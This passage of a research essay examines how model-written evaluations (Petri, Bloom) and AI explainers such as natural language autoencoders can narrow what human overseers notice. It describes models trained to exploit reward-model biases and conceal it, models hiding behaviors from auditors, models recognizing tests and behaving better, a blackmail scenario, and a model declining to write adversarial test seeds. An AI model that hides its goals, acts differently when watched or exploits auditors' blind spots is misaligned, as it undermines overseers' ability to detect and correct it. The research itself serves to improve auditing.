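*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) applied the method on a large scale. Its dataset on risks from advanced AI contains about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, including desire for wealth and willingness to cooperate with other AIs. One question is whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without people double-checking it. People wrote about a third of the questions, and an early version of Claude wrote the rest, guided by 160 examples from the researchers. Crowd workers spot-checked the results.

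*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024) compared questions that people and a model had written for the same categories. Claude 3 Haiku's rate of risky answers differed by 23 percentage points on average between the two sets. On power-seeking, it gave the risky answer to 25 percent of the human-written questions and 88 percent of the model-written ones. The researchers also found that the answer key for the whole power-seeking category was inverted. It is unclear whether they corrected the key before this comparison. If they did not, the 88 percent should be 12, and the gap would shrink from 63 points to 13.

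The power-seeking questions also differed in content. A simple classifier using embeddings of the questions distinguished human-written from model-written ones with 99 percent accuracy, although the researchers struggled to tell them apart when reading questions at random. Some of the classifier's accuracy may come from formatting, because the human-written questions always ended with "Answer:" and the model-written ones never did. When the researchers asked a language model to describe the differences, its output listed formality, readability, real-world context and a focus on certain topics.

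None of this shows that the model's questions were less varied than people's. Some of the model's questions appeared ten or more times in identical form, but the human-written questions also often covered the same subjects, such as the appeal of power and the US presidency.

The researchers then wrote new questions with newer models. They asked for 40 at a time and added one of 15 instructions to vary the framing, such as a historical setting or a moral dilemma. When they also told the model to use the topics common in the human-written questions, the classifier's accuracy fell to 70 percent and the average gap in answers fell to 2 or 3 points. So the model could cover the same topics as people, at least when given them. The final version left those topics out because the human-written questions did not cover everything of interest either.

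They also tried to measure coverage directly. From the 2022 model-written set to the new one, a score for how far the questions spread out in embedding space rose by 2.9 percent on average, and a score for how evenly they spread fell by 1 percent. The newer models and the 15 instructions therefore made little measurable difference, although the researchers have limited confidence in both scores. They did not report either score for the human-written questions, a comparison that would have been more useful to an overseer deciding whether to let a model write her tests.

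### Who chooses what Petri and Bloom look for

Models now write entire scenarios and act them out. Anthropic released a tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. It works in three steps:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation and what to look for in it.
2. An auditor model invents the details, plays the user and any software tools, and talks to the model under test over many turns.
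3. A judge model scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents the tool of the same name as a complement to Petri. The tool measures one behavior in depth. A person describes the behavior, and models work out how it might appear, write scenarios for it, act them out and score the results.

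| | What people choose | What a model writes | How the results are scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 dataset | 16 categories and 160 examples | About two thirds of the questions | A fixed answer key |
| Petri | The seeds and the qualities to score | The setting, the user's messages and the tools' replies | A judge model scores each quality |
| Bloom | One behavior, with optional examples | The scenarios and the conversation | A judge model rates the behavior from 1 to 10 |

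In all three, people decide which failures are worth looking for. Petri's first release had 111 seeds, which Anthropic called too few to explore many unusual behaviors. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. Anthropic's researchers get ideas for seeds from real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues, then drop those that seem redundant or uninformative. They include behaviors that may matter only in future models. But they also try draft seeds on older models that misbehave more readily, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and this may favor failures that models already show.

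The mix of seeds also determines how common a failure appears. Suppose a model lies whenever a scenario gives it a reason to, and each lie scores 0.5. If 10 of 181 seeds give it a reason, its average deception score is about 0.03, and if 40 do, the average is 0.11. Anthropic therefore advises using the scores only to compare models, because the number of seeds that could bring out a given behavior is "largely arbitrary."

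Many organizations now share these choices. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK government's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and added Bloom to it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with over 170 built-in seeds, and users can run all or some. Overseers who use only the built-in seeds will all miss whatever those seeds leave out, and they can write their own only for failures they have thought of.

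### What the writing model leaves out

Even when the trait is well chosen, the model that writes the scenarios can introduce gaps. Gupta and colleagues asked four models to write 100 questions each to test for political bias. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 wrote mostly opinion questions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 wrote mostly policy questions. Grok's questions leaned Democratic most often, Kimi's leaned conservative most often, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral.

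None of the four models wrote many questions about culture, the third type the researchers counted. Giving them web search or example questions, or adjusting how much they reasoned, did not change this. An overseer who noticed that one model's questions leaned to one side could balance them with another company's model, but none of these four would have supplied the missing questions about culture. The experiment had no human-written questions, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better. Every model's questions were spread fairly evenly across subjects such as the economy and foreign relations.

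The results also depend on which model plays the user. Three models played the user with a target that was meant to become more and more cheerful, and the target scored about 6 points higher on cheerfulness than an ordinary model. With GPT-5 as the user, it scored only about 1 point higher. An overseer who relied on GPT-5 might have concluded that this failure hardly existed.

When seeds were vague, Petri's auditor filled in implausible details, and it kept doing things that no real user would do. Anthropic's researchers rewrote seeds to include specific and varied names and places, and added a classifier that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor to rewrite. Together, these changes typically cut the rate at which Claude models recognized a test by 47 percent. So repetitive scenarios can not only leave gaps but also alert a model to a test, and it may then behave better than usual.

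A model may also refuse to write certain tests. *AlphaPetri*, a small pilot project, had models write Petri's seeds by repeatedly varying the most successful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often declined to write adversarial seeds, so the project relied on other models. Of 15 model-written seeds meant to bring out deception, 4 succeeded, compared with 5 of 15 written by people. The project aims to find tests that people would not think of, but four sample seeds it published are much alike, though four are too few to judge the rest. Each involves a senior job title and an urgent deadline, and three are set in finance.

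Models sometimes suggest a new kind of test. Anthropic had measured whether Claude favors itself by asking it to pick the best of several items, one of them labeled as its own work. When Gupta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 no examples, it devised a less direct kind of test, such as asking Claude to rank anonymous research abstracts, one of which described a training method similar to Claude's. The researchers considered this format valid, though it brought out the bias less reliably. When they gave the model examples of the labeled format, it followed them. In this case, people's examples made the model's tests more uniform.

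### An explainer that named the general concept

The best evidence that an AI explainer can give an auditor a concept comes from an auditing game, in which researchers train a fault into a model and see whether auditors can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had built for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. For example, reward models were said to give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

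The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits, not just notice one of them, such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. The cause was that the model had learned that these habits exploit errors in reward models.

Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents without one won less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, where the chocolate was described as one of the "known reward model biases" or in similar terms. The SAE built for the game had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the concept that connects them.

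Free text clearly expressed something here that a fixed dictionary did not, but the result has limits. The researchers had trained the SAE only on general data, and in an earlier version of the game, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the faulty model. The NLA's own training data did not include the Oxford documents, but it started as a copy of the faulty model, which had already learned from them. Auditors of a real model could also start from a copy of it. However, an NLA trained on a later layer named individual biases without mentioning reward models, so an overseer who picked that layer would have missed the concept.

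The agent also knew what a reward model was, since it searched the training data for the term in other runs. The NLA drew the agent's attention to a familiar concept at the right moment, which is easier than teaching it a new one. Using the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and advises caution about the results.

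Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports, so the win rates depend on its judgment. The first grading rules gave too little credit to reports whose evidence came from the model's internals, so the researchers added a rule to correct this. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rules until Opus's grades matched theirs, and used those rules for all runs. The added rule probably helped agents with an NLA most, since their evidence came from internals, but it seems fair because the purpose of the game was to find the cause by any route. Hand-grading a second set of reports once the rules were final would have been a stricter check. Any preference the grader has for models like itself should matter little, because the same auditor model wrote every report.

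### Replies in Russian

Researchers have also used NLA descriptions to trace a real fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, Claude replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The mention of vodka didn't seem to be the cause, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

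The descriptions suggested that Claude had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions of five such conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply well before Claude used it, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

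This happened before the message contained any plausible clue, so the researchers suspected the training data. If someone had translated a Russian user's message into English but left the answer in Russian, Claude would have learned to look for hints of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched for such examples and found them.

With an activation oracle, somebody has to think of the question first, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it difficult to imagine one that would have led them to the same observation. At the start of an audit, researchers often have only a vague idea of why a model did something, which is hard to turn into a precise question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an unprompted answer is better evidence. If they had asked an oracle whether Claude thought the user was Russian, it might have answered yes because the question suggested it.

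The second point is convincing. The first is plausible but hard to test, because a question always looks obvious afterward. Once a model has replied in Russian, "What does the model assume about this user's native language?" seems like a question researchers could think of, and Bazzani and Mossing asked much the same about the writers of essays. No one checked whether researchers without an NLA would have found the faulty data. A search for training examples whose question and answer are in different languages might have revealed it.

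The researchers already knew what a native language was, so the NLA gave them no new word. Its output suggested where to apply the idea, which led them to a fault they could confirm. This may be more useful to an overseer than a new term. The NLA played a smaller role in another investigation, in which Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, although its own calculations gave 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorized mislabeled math problems, and they used the NLA to follow up on that suspicion.

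NLA descriptions can also omit things the model has written in plain words. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions of the tokens right next to those statements did not mention the suspicion. The researchers usually read descriptions of only 50 random tokens per conversation, because describing every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. An overseer therefore has to decide where to look before she can learn anything from the NLA.

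### Auditors that search where they expect the fault

The auditing game also produced a sign of narrowing in the auditor. In some runs, the agent could search the data from every stage of training, while in others it could search only the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. Both groups could have found the invented Oxford documents, which were in the pretraining data, but the agents with less data did better.

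Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this happened because the agents seemed to assume that misaligned behavior comes from post-training, the later stages that shape a model into an assistant. Agents that had data from those stages mostly searched there, while agents that had only pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. The NLA didn't help in those runs and was almost a distraction.

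The agents already had the right search term, so a lack of words did not hold them back. They assumed, without being told, that the fault lay in post-training. Every copy of an auditor model is likely to share such an assumption, but a human auditor might well make it too, since post-training is a reasonable place to look first.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested in *AuditBench* whether an AI auditor depends too much on model-written summaries. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior and had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate them. The agent found the hidden behavior in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone, but in 30.9 percent when it could also read summaries of 50 Petri conversations with the same model.

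With the summaries, the agent got better at recognizing some behaviors and worse at recognizing others, which the average does not show. In 41 of 64 runs, it recognized models that defer to users who are wrong, up from 17 without the summaries. But it recognized models that care strongly about animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target roughly one-third as often as agents that did not. Half of those that read them used their questions to ask about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without summaries almost never raised and which was not among the 14 hidden behaviors.

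People and models both contributed to this narrowing. People wrote Petri's default seeds, which Sheshadri and colleagues describe as covering "a fairly narrow set of scenarios", mostly chances for high-stakes sabotage. The agent then used the summaries to decide what was worth checking. This resembles the anchoring in the experiments with human coders, although the drop was small overall and the agent was an inexpensive model.

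In one case, a target had been trained to become peppier as a conversation went on. The summaries described its rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents called it sycophancy and missed the behavior. An overseer who read only their reports would have picked up the same familiar but wrong term.

Feature labels also sometimes helped the agent. Some of the target models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this behavior in one of these models in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, whose labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government. Activation oracles raised the figure to 14. Across all the targets, however, SAEs helped little. Sometimes the agent saw a relevant label, such as one about the input format of programming contests, and still asked only general questions about code.

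The most effective tools used a second model to write many varied prompts for the target. With the best of them, the agent succeeded in 58 percent of runs. The same technique didn't help when the agent had to write the prompts itself, partly because the agent often didn't use it. One of these tools had the target write the user's next message. A target that praised only Anthropic's researchers began inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the target treated people from different companies. The agent found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with this tool, depending on how the target had been trained, but rarely found it with chat alone.

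### Running many auditors at once

If a single AI auditor gets stuck on one idea, an overseer can run many of them and combine their findings. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on the same faulty model that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used. A single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

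The parallel agents evidently did not all make the same mistake. But if each had an independent 13 percent chance of finding the answer, at least one of just four agents would find it 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). With many agents, the rate should have been higher. Either their errors overlapped, or the agent that combined the findings sometimes overlooked a correct one. A count of the different hypotheses would help to tell these explanations apart, but the researchers did not publish one. They had also used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may be too optimistic.

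Another agent in the same project held hundreds of conversations in parallel to search for worrying behavior, without a list of traits to look for. It found 7 of the 10 behaviors that researchers had hidden in test models. In real use, it revealed Claude's "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift toward spiritual themes. Here automated testing found something for overseers to name, though people had to read many transcripts to pick out what mattered.

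Anthropic addressed the risk of convergence in a related project, in which AI agents do safety research. It gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the same research problem to work on in parallel. To keep them from pursuing nearly identical ideas, it gave each a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reconsidering how much weight each training example should get.

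Claw Times, a website that summarized the results, reports that a team without separate starting points soon settled on one method, self-training, and did substantially worse. The researchers sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families of methods and tracked their variety with Shannon entropy, which McCann used for labels.

The result suggests that copies of one model tend toward the same ideas, and that even a vague hint can make their ideas differ. It comes from a secondhand account of agents researching training methods. The agents could see a score for each idea, which gave them reason to follow whatever scored well. They also shared their findings and code as they worked, so they may have converged partly by copying one another. Auditors working separately could not copy one another, but they would still start from the same model's assumptions.

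## Countermeasures and how well each has been tested

Researchers have proposed remedies for each of the four steps from repetitive labels to an overseer with a narrow perspective. They have tested most of these remedies only on models, or on people doing tasks other than oversight.

| Step | Remedy | Tests on models | Tests on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainers describe things with too little variety | Asking for several answers at once (Verbalized Sampling) | Yes, but not on feature labels | Only ratings of how varied the answers are |
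| | Testing labels against similar features (discrimination scoring) | None | None |
| | New words | Yes | None |
| | A restricted language for labels | Yes | 24 AI experts |
| Explainers share the same gaps | Mixed panels of models | Yes, on questions with known answers | None |
| People adopt the descriptions | Describing the evidence first | Not applicable | Yes, but in shopping, pricing and pathology |
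| What has no name goes unnoticed | Intervening on features | Yes | None |
| | Teaching people machine concepts | Yes | Four chess grandmasters |

### Adding words to a model's vocabulary

Hewitt and colleagues, who argue that people need new words for machine concepts, also built a way to make them. A language model converts each token it reads into a list of numbers called an embedding. To create a neologism, or new word, the researchers:

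1. Add a token to the vocabulary and give it an embedding of its own.
2. Put the token into ordinary requests, and pair each request with one answer that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't.
3. Adjust the new embedding until the model prefers the fitting answers, and leave every other part of the model frozen.

Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

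One of the new words replaced "ensure" in test requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Google's model Gemma never met the length limits when the request used "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word.

The researchers trained another new word to make Gemma's answers more varied. For the training examples, a stronger model wrote a series of answers to each request, trying to make each answer different from the ones before. Training then favored each answer over the previous one. The researchers tested the word by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a randomly chosen number. Ten random guesses would have a 69 percent chance. With the word, Gemma's guesses were far more varied. A similar word might get an explainer to offer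 more labels for the same feature, but nobody seems to have tried it.

Both words teach a human concept to a model, while an overseer needs to learn the model's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues tried to address this by training a word on pairs of answers that Gemma itself had rated high and low, so that the word meant good by Gemma's standards. Gemma gave answers that were "extremely" good in this sense an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, and answers that were "extremely not" good 3.2. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was bad in this sense, Gemma refused to give one, and refusals were often the answers it rated lowest. Someone could learn from this that Gemma tends to rate refusals low, but ordinary English can already express that.

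### How models describe the new words

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained a small Gemma model on seven new words for traits such as flattery, brevity and wrong answers. When they asked the model what each word meant, it often gave sensible definitions, though its training had included none. For example, it defined the word for wrong answers as a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers.

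To check a description, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how far the model's behavior moved toward the training examples:

share of gap closed = (x − base) / (training − base)

Here x is the result with the description, "base" is the model's normal result, and "training" is the average for the training examples. For instance, Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences per answer, and the training examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for that word. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer," Gemma wrote 15.8 sentences on average, closing (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65 percent, of the gap.

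Across the seven traits, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap on average, paragraph-long descriptions closed 83 percent, and the first synonym the model offered closed only 25 percent. This suggests that a long enough description in existing words can usually replace a new one. The clearest exception was a word that made the model use "like" very often. The description closed 32 percent of that gap, and the new word closed all of it.

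A description can pass this test and still mislead a person. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, reply with random words or characters, and misspell things. It closed 127 percent of the gap, so the resulting answers scored as even more wrong than the training examples. An overseer who read it would expect gibberish and might not think to look for fluent but false answers. A Gemini model wrote the descriptions by summarizing Gemma's answers to a twelve-question questionnaire, so they came from an AI explainer too.

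"Lack" has the opposite problem, because it influences models but people can't see what it means to them. It also cut the typical answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. If an explainer used "lack" in a label, an overseer would have no reason to think of brevity, and a second explainer that also associated the word with brevity might approve the label.

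In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a new word for answers that are more probable than a reference answer, according to a stronger Gemini model. This quality has no everyday name. With the new word in the prompt, 67 percent of answers had the quality, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. New words are meant for machine concepts like this one, but the researchers did not test whether people could learn to recognize it.

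A new word may have no advantage for concepts that people can already describe. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain instructions on the model Mistral 7B. For answers of under 50 words, the new word closed 95.5 percent of the gap and the instruction 94.8 percent. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the new word closed 69.2 percent and the instruction 85.7 percent. When one request used both new words, their figures fell to 84.5 percent for length and 23.4 percent for suitability for schoolchildren. This is evidence against the hope that new words will combine as easily as ordinary words do, although these two were trained separately and combinations worked better in the Gemma experiments. When asked about its word for child-friendly answers, Mistral occasionally coined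 other words, such as "poornessily", probably out of confusion.

Some later work uses new words without involving people. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a token to represent a trait, uses the token as a prompt during further training, and removes it before deployment.

### A deliberately restricted language

Explainers might also serve overseers better with less freedom in how they write. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, had GPT-4o mini label SAE features in a small formal language, modeled on the patterns that programmers use to search text. The language has three basic parts:

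- A symbol matches an exact piece of text.
- A lexeme matches any form of a word, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches anything in a category of meaning, such as the names of colors.

A label can put parts in sequence, offer alternatives or limit a part to a context such as politics. For example, one feature responds to phrases like "expected to", and its label is

`[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`

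The first part matches "expect", "expects" or "expected", and the second requires "to" immediately afterward, so the label covers "expects to" but not "expected a". A free-text label for the same feature also included the detail that the phrase often indicates a prediction about the future, which is true but not needed to activate the feature.

The language restricts grammar more than vocabulary, because an explainer can put any word inside a part. It could therefore produce enough different labels for a large dictionary, though Boggust and colleagues did not count how many it produced. It can describe only the text that a feature responds to, not what the feature makes the model do. Boggust and colleagues designed the language by examining thousands of features and adding parts until it could describe them all. If they missed a kind of feature, everyone who uses the language will have trouble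 describing it.

Boggust and colleagues report that semantic regexes are as accurate as free text. Their averages for one set of Gemma features support this for only one of four scores:

| What the score tests | Semantic regexes | Better of two free-text methods |
|---|---|---|
| Whether new texts written from the label activate the feature | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Whether a judge can use the label to tell activating texts from random ones (detection) | 0.79 | 0.86 |
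| Whether the texts that the label matches are activating ones (purity) | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Whether the label fits what the model writes when the feature is stronger | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The statistical test of equal accuracy allowed semantic regexes a shortfall of 5 percent. The first score was the only one on which they passed for all three sets of features. They beat the weaker free-text method on several scores, but an overseer who used them instead of the stronger free-text method would lose some accuracy.

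Semantic regexes are easier to compare than free-text labels. When Boggust and colleagues labeled the same feature repeatedly from different example texts, two semantic regexes were identical 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 percent and zero for the two free-text methods. Part of this advantage comes from length, because two long labels can mean the same thing without matching word for word. The free-text method with no identical labels had a median label length of 139 characters, compared with 41 for semantic regexes.

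Identical labels can be useful even though McCann's measure counts them as collisions. Two features in different layers of Gemma responded to the word "Advertisement". Their free-text labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", which a reader could take for two different concepts. Their semantic regexes were identical, so a reader could see that the features were probably redundant. Uniform labels also let researchers compare features by counting the parts of each label. Boggust and colleagues found that labels in later layers had more parts and more fields, which suggests that later layers contain more complex features. With free text, someone would have to judge the complexity of every label to get the same result.

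A study with 24 AI experts also compared semantic regexes with free-text labels. Each expert read labels for six features, three in each format. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The score was the strongest activation from the three phrases minus the activation from the near miss. Participants did as well or better with semantic regexes on 9 of the 12 features. On a feature for times followed by "p.m.", everyone who read the semantic regex included "p.m." in their phrases, while one person who read the free-text label took it to mean any time in the evening.

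Free text was clearly better for two features. One responded to days of the week when they appeared in full sentences, but its semantic regex mentioned only the days, so many people wrote single words such as "Monday", which barely activated it. Only about six people read each label, and the researchers had chosen features for which both labels were accurate. The free text also came from the wordier of the two methods. Shorter free-text labels might have helped people just as much, so we can't tell from the study whether the benefit came from the structure or the brevity.

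### Describing the evidence before reading the AI's account

A mixed panel may supply labels that none of the leading models produce, but an overseer who reads the panel's labels first could still anchor on them. She might reduce this anchoring by describing the evidence herself before reading any model's account.

Reading the evidence before an AI summary may reduce the summary's influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues asked 278 shoppers for their opinions of four products, including a camera and a dog leash. After a product description, some people read an AI summary of customer reviews and then the reviews, while others read the reviews first. The researchers reversed the verdicts of some summaries so that they sometimes conflicted with the reviews. Summaries changed opinions more when people read them first. Reviews had about the same influence in either position,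 so reading them after a summary still helped to correct the impression it had made.

Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them, so an overseer's confidence that she has kept an open mind is weak evidence that she has. Because the study measured attitudes and willingness to buy, which have no right answer, it can't show that reading the reviews first led to better judgments.

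Forming a judgment first doesn't fully protect it from the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates alone, then again with AI advice. In their final estimates, they gave their own first assessments only slightly more weight than the AI's advice. The advice influenced them whether following it would improve or worsen the estimate, and its influence was stronger under time pressure. An overseer who writes her own description first may still revise it toward the explainer's, but she will have a record of what she first thought.

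Explanations may add to the influence. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes an experiment in which people estimated sale prices alone and then saw a model's estimate. Without an explanation, they stayed closer to their first answers, but they tended to move closer to the model's estimate when they also saw how much each piece of information had contributed to it. A modified form of the explanation did not have this effect, so the form of the explanation may matter as well as the order.

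The labeling experiments with human coders give a rough idea of how much time it would add to label without suggestions first. At the speeds of Choi and colleagues' three uninterrupted experts, a 10,000-word transcript would take 104 minutes to label without suggestions and 44 minutes with them. Doing both would take up to 148 minutes, more than three times as long as using suggestions from the start. Schroeder and colleagues' workers were no faster with suggestions, so labeling without them first would less than double the time.

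The effect on accuracy probably depends on how often the model is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, unassisted people were right more often than the model on claims where its confidence was low, so their independent answers were useful. On tasks where the model is usually right, people who keep their first answers could do worse.

An overseer could limit the work by describing only a random sample herself, say 50 transcripts out of 1,000, and comparing her list of failures with the explainer's, as AttenTrack did with its themes. But a sample of 50 would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in ten thousand conversations. Nobody seems to have tested whether working in this order leaves people with more concepts.

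### Checking a label by changing the model

An overseer and an explainer can agree on a label and both be wrong. Intervening on the feature tests the label against the model's behavior, without relying on either one's choice of words. The last score in the table for semantic regexes comes from such a test:

1. Have the model continue some random text while its software holds the feature's activity high, which researchers call steering.
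2. Have the model continue random text with the feature switched off.
3. Ask a judge model whether the label fits the continuations in each case.

If an explainer labels a feature "legal text" but strengthening the feature makes the model apologize, the label is wrong or incomplete, however precise it sounds. Strengthening features can also distinguish those that share a label. If one "plural nouns" feature makes the model write more plurals and another makes it write equations, an overseer knows they need different labels.

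Average scores on this test were low. Across the three sets of features, they were between 0.40 and 0.52 for the better free-text method and between 0.28 and 0.38 for semantic regexes. Scores varied so much between features that many labels must have fit the model's behavior well and many others hardly at all.

An accurate label can still get a low score. Explainers usually write labels from the texts that activate a feature, while this test measures the feature's effect on the model's output. A feature could respond reliably to legal text but have little effect on the words that follow. Its label would correctly describe when the feature is active but wouldn't help an overseer who wants to know what it does.

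Passing the test doesn't mean a person will understand the label. In a similar check, researchers substituted "lack" for a new word and judged the description by what the model then did. "Lack" did fairly well because the model responded to it as a request for brevity, which no human reader would have guessed.

Like editing an NLA's description, intervention can't supply a concept that nobody has proposed. For example, a feature might make a chatbot both apologize and accept users' false claims, but an explainer labels it "apologies". When researchers strengthen the feature, the chatbot apologizes more and the label passes. The chatbot also accepts more false claims in the test transcripts, but the judge is instructed to look only for what the label mentions. A person who read the transcripts might notice, but in an automated pipeline probably nobody would read them.

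Researchers could measure many behaviors after every intervention, not only the one named in the label. That would catch the false agreement if someone had included it among those behaviors. They could also ask a language model to describe any difference between the two sets of continuations without showing it a label. This might reveal something new, but the description would still come from an explainer with the same habits and gaps.

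### Teaching people concepts that nobody had proposed

The researchers who taught AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters had found those concepts without naming them first. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from the way AlphaZero chooses a move. It searches through possible continuations of the game and picks the best. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that distinguish the continuation it chose from ones it rejected:

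v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here v is the direction that represents the concept, z⁺ is the activation at a position in the chosen continuation, and z⁻ is the activation at the matching position in a rejected one. The condition has to hold at each step of the continuation. The method favors directions with few nonzero entries and doesn't require anyone to specify the concept in advance.

Most of the candidate directions, each representing a concept, were not useful. To check whether a concept was teachable, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They removed 27.1 percent of the rest because the concepts did not seem new. A concept counted as new if patterns in AlphaZero's games could reproduce its direction more accurately than patterns in human games could.

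The four grandmasters each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept before the lesson and four new ones after it. In the lesson, they reviewed the first puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
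| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle given before the lesson, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn push weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. A grandmaster who studied this concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles beforehand and 2 of 4 afterward.

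The study had no control group of players who studied other strong positions for the same length of time. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves, though they think this is less likely for players at this level. They did include a control for the AI students by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students that trained on a concept's positions learned more, but they also did better on random positions, so part of what they learned was general skill. The same could be true of the grandmasters.

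The statistics are also weaker than they look. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But if 8 concepts improved, 3 stayed the same and 2 got worse, the standard error should be at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be significant, but by a much smaller margin. Differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles could also account for some of the gain.

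Schut and colleagues showed the grandmasters examples of each concept without naming it, because they found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them. If the gains are real, an overseer might learn some machine concepts better from well-chosen examples than from any label an explainer could write.

Finding and teaching concepts this way would be harder in a language model. AlphaZero's search ranks continuations by how likely they are to win, which gives researchers a reliable contrast to learn from and players a correct answer to compare with their own. There is no such ranking for whether a chatbot means to deceive a user. Schut and colleagues also chose top grandmasters for the study because they suspected only experts at the limit of human knowledge could learn these concepts.
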